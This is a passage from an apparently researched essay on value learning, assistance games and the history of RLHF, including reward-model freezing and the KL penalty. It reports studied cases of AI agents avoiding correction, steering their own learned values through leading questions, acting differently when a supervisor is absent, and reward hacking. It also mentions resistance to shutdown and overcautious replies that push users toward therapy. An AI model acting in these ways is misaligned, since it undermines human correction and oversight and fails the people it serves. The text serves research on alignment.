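The objection refutes the claim that uncertainty alone will keep a machine correctable. Uncertainty still helps, since a robot that is 60% sure about the drawings has a good reason to ask. But this protection is weakest when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when the family need it most. The robot that misread the forgetful parent became more confident in its mistake as it gathered evidence.

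### Whether the fixed objective has moved up a level

An assistance robot, like Dewey's agent, still has a fixed objective, and only its beliefs about how to satisfy it change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the robot should have "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human".

The designers also have to write the starting probabilities for θ and a model of how people with a given θ behave. Arbital points out that an AI would have the same reason to resist changes to these rules as an ordinary maximizer has to resist changes to its utility function. So the designers still have to get these rules right in advance, even though the AI learns the objective while it acts.

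Russell thought this description understated the progress. He argued that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down a correct algorithm is much easier than guessing the answer, and nobody would say the algorithm merely moves the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said nobody knows a correct rule, and an AI with a wrong one would still have no reason to let people shut it down.

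Both points seem right, and they concern different mistakes. If an assistance robot starts out thinking that the family probably don't care about the vase, it can correct this after a few shouts, whereas the two-stage robot can't. But if the designers left the vase out of θ altogether, shouting can never teach the robot that it matters. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis reports a result of this kind: when a robot's model omits something that the person cares about, the probability that the robot acts suboptimally stays positive indefinitely. Continuing to learn the objective while acting makes many errors about particular values correctable, but not errors about how values show up in behaviour.

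### Avoiding feedback

Shah's case for continuing to learn draws on control theory. In principle, a car could be programmed to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors, by predicting the weather, the friction of the road and every other car, but in practice small errors would build up and it would crash. A car with sensors only has to notice that it is drifting and correct itself. A machine that acts over many years would use new information about what people want in the same way. Shah also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because the driver knows the destination but people don't fully know what they want, so the process by which they find out needs protection too.

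Adding a sensor isn't enough if the robot has a reason to cover it. An archived note on Arbital describes a simple design that repeatedly picks the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and then maximizes it. A delivery robot of this kind assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting a parcel at home and 40% to the office, so it heads for the home. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will correct the robot if it is going the wrong way.

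The robot's current reward function assigns 1 to a home delivery and 0 to an office delivery. If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance the user will send it to the office, so its expected reward is only 0.6. It will therefore take a detour to avoid the user, as long as the detour reduces its reward by less than 0.4. Soares's design, which acted on its current ratings as though they were final, had the same weakness.

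The note gives two ways to fix this. First, the robot could learn preferences about its own conduct as well as about deliveries. If asked, the user would obviously say that the robot shouldn't hide from them. This is somewhat ad hoc, but it suits machines with limited memory and computing power. Second, the robot could follow Dewey's approach and treat the user's wishes as an unknown fact. Its expected value is then 0.6 if it avoids the user and 1 if it meets them, so it would accept a detour that reduced this value by up to 0.4 to get the correction. This is more principled, but harder to apply when the robot can't calculate the probabilities exactly. According to the note, both solutions are workable and the problem isn't a serious obstacle to value learning.

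### Steering what the agent learns

A robot that wants feedback may still try to influence it. Armstrong calls updating one's values "value selection", and describes it either as a changing probability distribution or as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to choose the next agent's values. The second description makes it easy to see that the current agent has an incentive to choose values convenient for itself.

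In the drawings example, suppose the robot treats whatever the family says about its wishes as true. It can ask a neutral question, which gets an honest answer, or a leading one, such as "Shall I get rid of this old junk?" A distracted parent says yes to the leading question 90% of the time, whatever the drawings are.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Value the robot expects if it believes every answer | 6 | 9 |
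| Actual value to the family if the robot obeys the answer | 6 | −1.8 |
| Value expected by a robot that knows how parents answer | 6 | 0 |

The robot in the first row asks the leading question because a yes is worth 10 under its own rule. The robot in the last row prefers the neutral question because it knows that the answer to the leading question would tell it nothing. Its probability would stay at 0.6, so it would leave the drawings alone and score 0.

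This reflects a general fact about Bayes' rule. If a robot has a fixed model of how evidence depends on the truth, the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals the probability it holds now. The neutral question has a 60% chance of moving the robot's probability to 1 and a 40% chance of moving it to 0, which averages 0.6. The robot can choose how much to learn, but it can't expect to shift its belief in a convenient direction.

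An online exchange titled *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* is partly about this point. One participant argued that assuming everything people say about their preferences is true means giving up the Bayesian approach. The usual approach would model how preferences lead to statements, and people who work on IRL believe they can build good enough models of this. That answers the charge in the title in principle, but if the designers wrongly assume that parents answer leading questions honestly, the robot in the last row will behave like the robot in the first.

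The Bayesian argument also doesn't cover changes to the wishes themselves. In the original assistance game θ never changes, so a robot can't alter it by persuasion. Real parents can start to care less about drawings if a robot keeps telling them that drawings are clutter. A robot that assumes θ is constant would then treat their new attitude as evidence of what they always wanted. To prevent this, Hibbard proposed using the values people hold at the start.

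### Solving assistance games

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts while part of the state, here θ, is hidden from it. POMDPs are very hard to solve because the agent has to track a probability for each possible value of the hidden state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) used the fact that the human knows θ to cut the complexity by an exponential factor, and also relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

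In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a person builds a house from blocks in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each block that brings the building closer to the plan earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

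Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. It adds outputs to AlphaZero's neural network that predict the plan and the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to find moves that are likely to help. Prediction and action are separate parts of the algorithm, but both run throughout the game, so the search never receives a finished objective.

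Working with a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant placed about 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the standard algorithm placed about 7%. The assistant did as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. Explicitly predicting the goal helped in training, but the finished assistant didn't need to plan with those predictions.

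Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. The other four were done in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 |
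| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This is good evidence that an agent can usefully learn a goal while acting on it, at least when the goal is a fixed arrangement of blocks. The study did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single small move, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

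The method still needs a model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs from 18 recorded sessions with five people, combined with a planning algorithm. Models based on the assumption that people act almost optimally predicted real players' behavior poorly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs the person is still learning. Help usually improved the results, but a robot that wrongly assumed the person already knew the payoffs could do worse than no robot.

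Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before it responds. The preference can change between rounds. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between the reward the pair earned and what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned in hindsight. They also prove a hardness result for doing better than a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. When the human and assistant share a string of random numbers, the regret can grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is then about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. These guarantees cover games with finite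 lists of preferences and actions, which are far from open-ended help.

Laidlaw and colleagues call assistance games a "poorly studied" way to train AI assistants, and say researchers had largely dismissed them for complex settings. One difficulty is that designers of a deep learning system can't simply write a belief about θ into it. In the Astral Codex Ten exchange, Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts people can program. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest another route. A language model would train on whole conversations with a simulated user whose task it isn't told at first, and a second model, which is given the task, would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and little to gain from fooling the user into thinking it had succeeded.

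## Human feedback given during training: the experiments of 2017 and 2018

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used a simpler method than the assistance game. Much as in the two-stage picture, they used a reward model and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, but they kept collecting human feedback while the policy trained. They and later researchers also tried stopping the feedback early or freezing the reward model, which comes close to directly testing the two-stage picture.

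### Three processes at once

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, using an algorithm that runs three processes.

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the clip in which better things happen, or calls a tie. If they can't tell, the software discards the pair.
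3. The software refits the reward model to the comparisons people have made so far.

These processes all run at the same time. The person compares clips of the policy's behavior, the comparisons are used to update the reward model, and the updated reward model is used to train the policy. If the family trained their tidying robot this way, they would start comparing clips while it was still pushing toys around at random, and its reward would change as they answered.

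Reinforcement learning is harder when the reward changes, so Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that tolerate such changes and adjusted one of them to explore more. They also collected more comparisons early in training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and they collected the rest at a decreasing rate. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence after the policy's behaviour had shifted. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the reward model was no longer being trained on the earliest ones.

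The method needed little human time. People took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours over a whole task. With 700 comparisons, the robotics policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed, and the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The method could also teach behaviour that nobody had a reward function for. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright each time.

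### From comparisons to rewards

People only say which clip is better, so the software needs a rule that connects their choices to numerical rewards. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning pairwise choices into scores:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips. The formula is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. It works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

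Suppose the reward model gives 2 to a clip in which the tidying robot puts toys away and 1 to a clip in which it straightens a rug. The formula predicts that a parent will prefer the toys with probability

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the parent's answer. If the parent prefers the toys, the loss is 0.31. If the parent prefers the rug, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores together almost three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart had the parent preferred the toys. If parents chose the toys nine times in ten over many such comparisons, the gap between the scores would settle at about 2.2.

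Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two reward totals, so adding 100 to both would leave it unchanged. The software therefore rescales the rewards to a fixed average and spread before the policy uses them.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, so a single slip can't force a large change in the reward model. The assumption allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, such as always overlooking the vase.

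### Earlier systems that learned from feedback

Researchers had combined human feedback with learning for years before 2017. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), a human trainer shapes an agent's behaviour using only positive and negative signals (Knox and Stone, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, 2010). TAMER also learns a reward function, but its experiments used much simpler tasks, in which an agent can learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly.

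Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, came closer to the 2017 algorithm. They had robot swarms in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate what each robot should do, but can recognize good behaviour. In each round, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a better policy. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent policies for two standard test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses in a simulated cancer treatment.

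Akrour and colleagues wrote that learning the objective accurately was "but a means" to a good policy. They also pointed out that IRL algorithms, like APRIL, work in a loop. They find the best policy for the current reward function, change the function so that the expert's demonstration beats that policy, and repeat. But the demonstration stays the same throughout, so the loop adds nothing new from the expert, whereas each cycle of APRIL adds a human judgment about something the robot has just done.

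The short clips also had a precedent in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, in which Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an expert compare short runs of two policies from the same starting state. In their experiments, a statistical model generated the expert's answers, and their method assumed that the expert had a particular target policy in mind.

The main advance in 2017 was scale. Akrour and colleagues had worked on small problems and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features. The 2017 policies controlled simulated bodies with dozens of moving parts or played Atari from the screen image, and their reward models were neural networks. Partly because people compared short clips, Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as APRIL used, with less than ten times as much human time.

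### Asking all the questions first

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their algorithm one at a time to see which ones mattered. One version was a small-scale example of the two-stage picture, because they collected every comparison at the beginning of training and then let the policy learn from the resulting reward model.

These tests used synthetic labels, which a program produces by picking the clip with the higher true reward. Each robotics result is an average of five runs with 700 labels. Each Atari result is an average of three runs with 5,500 labels, except that the early-feedback version had 5,000.

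The early-feedback version did poorly, and its policies sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

Christiano and colleagues blamed the change in the policy's behaviour during training. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips did not show, so the reward model has captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player probably loses many points and wins few, so its clips would show clearly that missing the ball is bad but reveal little about how to score. The reward model might then learn that losing a point is worth −1 but not that winning one is worth +1.

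| Way of playing | Points won | Points lost | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacking | 8 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The reward model correctly rates the rally above the untrained play, so following it helps at first. It then steers the policy away from attacks, which risk losing a point. A person watching at that stage could prefer clips in which the player scores, but in this version nobody is asked again.

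Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The test supports this for their method, but it puts the two-stage picture at a disadvantage because all the comparisons came from policies that had barely begun to learn, whereas IRL would normally start from people who are good at the task. The poor results might therefore reflect bad early data rather than a general problem with learning the whole objective before maximizing it.

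### Freezing a reward model after it has learned

In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested the fixed objective under more favorable conditions. They trained policies on nine games, including three that are hard to explore, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a policy that starts from random play makes little progress. To help with this, they first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player, then improved it with a reward model and further comparisons.

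A full run lasted 50 million steps and used up to 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start. The labelled clips covered at most 340,000 steps, or about 0.7% of the policy's experience. At the paper's assumed labelling speed, 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Each reward model had learned from clips of beginners, improving players and a fully trained policy. If a finished objective is what matters, the new agent should have learned more easily than the original, which had to learn from a reward model that was still improving.

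The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with live feedback in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In this example of overoptimization, the agents found loopholes in the frozen reward model, so its scores kept rising while the true game scores collapsed.

The paper partly explains where the loopholes came from. The reward models usually matched the true score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25 steps, so they could give the right amount of credit at slightly the wrong moment. Agents could exploit this in some games. Similarly, if a tidying robot's reward model gave credit when a toy was above the toy box, just before it dropped in, the robot could collect the reward repeatedly by waving one toy over the box. The reward model also had little to learn from in two of the three games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private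 Eye, because points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and these comparisons end in ties.

The same loopholes can appear with live feedback, but they don't last. Once an exploit becomes a noticeable part of the policy's behaviour, it shows up in the clips, the annotator marks those clips as worse, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewards it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they had frozen the feedback, though the true score did drop temporarily during live training, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

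### What live feedback didn't correct

Most of the 2018 experiments used synthetic labels, and the runs with human annotators show a different weakness. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself doesn't deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Letting the ball drop then sometimes increased the policy's learned reward, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted.

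More comparisons from the same annotators wouldn't fix this, since the reward model was trained on their judgments. Live feedback can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts how people would rate a new kind of behaviour, but not the mistakes people make when they judge a two-second clip by the wrong standard.

The experiments also provide little evidence about behaviour whose faults the annotator cannot see. The robot that sweeps the mess behind the sofa would look fine in every clip, but an annotator watching an Atari clip sees the whole screen, where a loophole that lowers the game score is usually visible.

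### Why a reward model may suit only its own policy

It is still odd that a reward model could train one agent and then fail to train another on the same game. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this in simpler settings. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train new policies that started from random behaviour.

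One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the original policy better but made new policies trained from the learned reward model worse. The experiment repeated reward learning ten times at each setting and trained five new policies from each reward model, so this result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

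They suggest this happened because a well-trained policy mostly produces good clips. When training lasted eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed high-reward behaviour, while with one million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A reward model trained mostly on clips of good running can distinguish excellent running from decent running, but it is a poor training signal for a new policy that still falls over. The original policy had passed that stage before the reward model became unreliable for it.

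A second experiment used a small world with two rooms, in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely went outside, so few clips showed the outer room, and a single neural network sometimes gave places there a very high reward by accident. Some new policies trained on a single network did substantially better than the original, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing, because the accidental rewards could draw them away from the inner room. Averaging five networks lowered these accidental rewards, and all the new policies then did at least as well as the original ones. The averaging hardly changed the original policies, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

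McKinney and colleagues argue that a method has learned a policy, not a reward function, if its reward function can't train a new agent. On this view, the reward function was a useful aid in learning the policy. This fits Akrour and colleagues' stated aims and the 2017 decision to discard old Atari labels, which makes sense if the reward model only has to be right about what the policy is doing now. However, McKinney and colleagues ran small experiments with synthetic labels, and the effect of extra training on HalfCheetah did not appear in the two-room world. They were also unsure whether the failures in Atari had the same cause.

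### What was kept and what was dropped

The 2017 paper still describes its method in two-stage terms, saying that the approach is to "learn a reward function from human feedback and then to optimize" it. A few paragraphs later, it says that the algorithm fits the reward function while "simultaneously training a policy", so the word "then" gives the logical order of the two steps, not their order in time.

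Much of the two-stage design remains. The reward function is a separate network, so training has an explicit objective. Human judgments reach the policy only through that network. At any moment, the optimizer tries to maximize the current reward function as if it were correct. Christiano and colleagues note that their method is a special case of an assistance game, in which the human can only state preferences. But their policy doesn't reason about what it has yet to learn, so, like the two-module robot, it has no reason to leave the pie unfilled until Alice comes home.

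These experiments dropped the finished objective. The reward function is never final while the policy is learning, so there is no single point at which it passes from one process to another. People also have to keep giving feedback during training, because their most useful judgments are about behaviour that the policy produces only after it has trained for a while.

The difference from the two-stage picture is partly a matter of degree. Ibarz and colleagues divided each run into 500 blocks of 100,000 steps and kept the reward model fixed within each block. When real people did the labelling, new labels arrived about every six hours, or once every 12 blocks. The policy was therefore always maximizing a fixed objective, but each objective lasted only a short time. The collapses happened when one objective stayed fixed for the full 50 million steps.

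### When a fixed reward is enough

Freezing a reward model doesn't always lead to disaster. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ran experiments on seven tasks in which an agent can exploit the environment's rewards. In one, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but it gets a spurious 5 points each time it steps on a cell at the bottom. They trained a reward model on early experience that contained no exploits, froze it, and continued training the policy on the frozen model.

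In five of the seven tasks, this simple approach matched an agent trained on the true reward. It failed badly in a task called Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell and the agent loses points for crossing that cell only if a supervisor is watching. The supervisor was always present in the early data but only half the time later. In nine of ten runs, the agent with the frozen model did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. The approach also failed in a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In a simulated walking task, the average result was good, but in one run the policy exploited errors in the frozen model and its true performance collapsed.

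These reward models learned from numerical rewards rather than human comparisons, and the later evidence was corrupt. A reward model that kept learning from all the evidence would have learned that the spurious 5 points were good. Freezing the reward model prevented this, whereas in the Atari experiments it deprived the agent of good evidence.

The full method of Opryshko and colleagues is meant to avoid both problems. When the agent receives a reward that its current model didn't predict, the software makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without. It scores both policies by the agent's current estimate of reward, and keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. This resembles the "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues, which judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Opryshko and colleagues' method performed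 about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, although training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long on the robotics tasks. The method needs uncorrupted early data, and without any it did no better than an ordinary agent.

People can also use feedback to repair an objective that somebody wrote by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed reward function and learn a correction to add to it:

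repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction.

One of their examples is a fleet of self-driving cars merging onto a motorway. The designers want shorter journeys, so they hand-write a reward equal to the average speed of all the vehicles. A policy that maximizes this reward blocks the slip road so that nobody can join and slow the traffic down.

In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. It then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the fitting method favours leaving it unchanged. If the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one, because hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something undesirable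 too highly. For the blocked slip road, this adds a penalty for blocking it and leaves the rest of the reward mostly unchanged.

The method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch in all four test environments, which also included pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and the tomato garden. It used between 361 and 6,241 simulated comparisons per round. The method depends on a starting reward that carries some information about the task. When the researchers started with a random neural network instead, the method didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato garden.

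Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the test McKinney and colleagues had recommended. They held the repaired reward fixed and trained new policies on it in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and these policies did nearly as well as possible. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used to repair the reward, because nobody has checked the reward against the behaviour that longer training would produce.

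## Staged, repeated and continuous feedback in language-model training

The Atari experiments suggested that people should keep giving feedback while a policy trains. OpenAI researchers did this in 2019 when they applied the method to language models, but they went back to separate stages the following year, mostly for practical reasons.

### The standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known description of the staged method. The team used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments.

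1. Imitate demonstrations. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the language model learns to produce similar ones. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Fit a reward model. The language model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranks them. A reward model learns to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts, and one ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.
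3. Optimize against the reward model. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts. Nobody labels these answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to raise the scores.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call the last two steps "two-stage RLHF" and describe them as the standard framework for aligning language models. They resemble the two-stage picture of value learning, but the policy can already write competent answers before the reward model exists, so optimization only has to adjust its behaviour.

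The optimizer's objective also includes more than the reward model's score. Besides the KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the language model for predicting ordinary text well, because reinforcement learning had made it worse at some standard language tests.

### How the KL penalty limits the optimizer

The KL penalty lowers the reward for an answer that has become much more likely than it was after step 1. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model learned from.

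The penalty had another function in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Labelers judged only whether a continuation of a story was cheerful or vividly descriptive. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic, so the original language model supplied part of the objective.

We can calculate the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, it is

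π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the model after step 1, r is the reward model's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each probability under π_ref by a factor that grows with the score.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The language model could give an ordinary answer that the reward model scores 0, a better one that it scores 2, or a bizarre one that it mistakenly scores 10.

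| Penalty strength β | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 44.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% |

With β at 1, the policy gives the better answer much more often and rarely gives the bizarre one. Halving β makes the bizarre answer almost certain. The penalty therefore protects against errors in the reward model only if the overrated answers were rare enough to begin with and the designers chose a suitable β.

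Real training usually stops short of this ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues found a large gap between the trained and ideal policies after two million practice continuations, and longer training mostly closed it. Short training also provides some protection, because a policy that never produces the bizarre answer can't earn reward for it.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened and optimization grew stronger, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with lower ratings from people. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a simulated judge instead of human labelers.

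A strong penalty also discourages the policy from giving good answers that the original model rarely gave. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that the usual penalty restricts the policy too much because it applies to the probability of every token, or piece of a word. They trained a reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps mainly what matters for human preference. Answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation, far from the original model's answers. Their method penalizes that distance instead, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

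### Why OpenAI went back to batches

Ziegler and colleagues began with live feedback. While training a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, they kept sending its newest outputs to labelers, and their software refitted the reward model 19 times. They wanted to avoid training the reward model only on the original model's text and then using it to score very different text.

They also trained versions for which they collected all the labels in advance. For continuing stories, with 5,000 labels each, these did about as well as the live versions. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the live version on 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. These figures are noisy because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

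Even so, Ziegler and colleagues decided to give up live collection. Their system had to gather labels, refit the reward model and train the policy all at once, so a bug in any part stopped everything. They often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. Quality control was also harder, because by the time they identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

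There was one serious failure of quality control. The summarizer trained with live feedback copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers suspected that some labelers were using copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. More feedback from the same people would have encouraged the copying, and collecting it live made the problem harder to notice.

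One proposed compromise was for developers to collect a batch of labels, fit a reward model, and freeze it while the policy trained. They would then collect labels on the new policy's outputs and fit another reward model, so each one would be used for only one round.

Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan and called it "offline", although they alternated between sending large batches to labelers and retraining on all the labels collected so far. The slower pace gave them time to train labelers, answer their questions and monitor their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). In the 2019 project, where people chose the best of four summaries, labelers had agreed with researchers 46% of the time, and researchers with one another about 60%.

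Ouyang and colleagues followed the same approach for InstructGPT. They noted that developers can keep alternating between reward-model training and reinforcement learning, using answers from each new policy to train the next reward model. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations and some from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT's training was closer to a single pass through the stages than the method required.

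### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the stages roughly every week, training models with up to 52 billion parameters. In each round, crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose between pairs of responses. The researchers added these choices to the existing data and trained new reward models, then new policies.

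Bai and colleagues did this because their reward models were least reliable at high scores. They had shown this by splitting their data in half, fitting a reward model to each half, and training a policy against one of the models. The two models gave similar measures of the policy's progress for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. They attributed this to a shortage of excellent answers in the data. A policy trained to score highly could supply such answers for people to judge.

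A controlled test supported the idea. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. A second learned from the same number, split equally among early models, models that picked the best of several answers, and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the amount of data and the training settings were the same, the improvement must have come from the choice of answers people compared.

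A drawback of repeated feedback is that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so comparisons between them are less informative. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by showing crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

An earlier problem in the same project came from instructing crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses when testing for harm. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to difficult requests. Some policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed this.

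These papers are several years old. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan wrote in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) that leading developers had moved to repeated rounds of RLHF, but the reports they cite for this date from 2022 and 2023. More recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers in 2026 described periodic retraining as a method "known to improve performance" and treated the computation it requires as the main obstacle to doing it more often.

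### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

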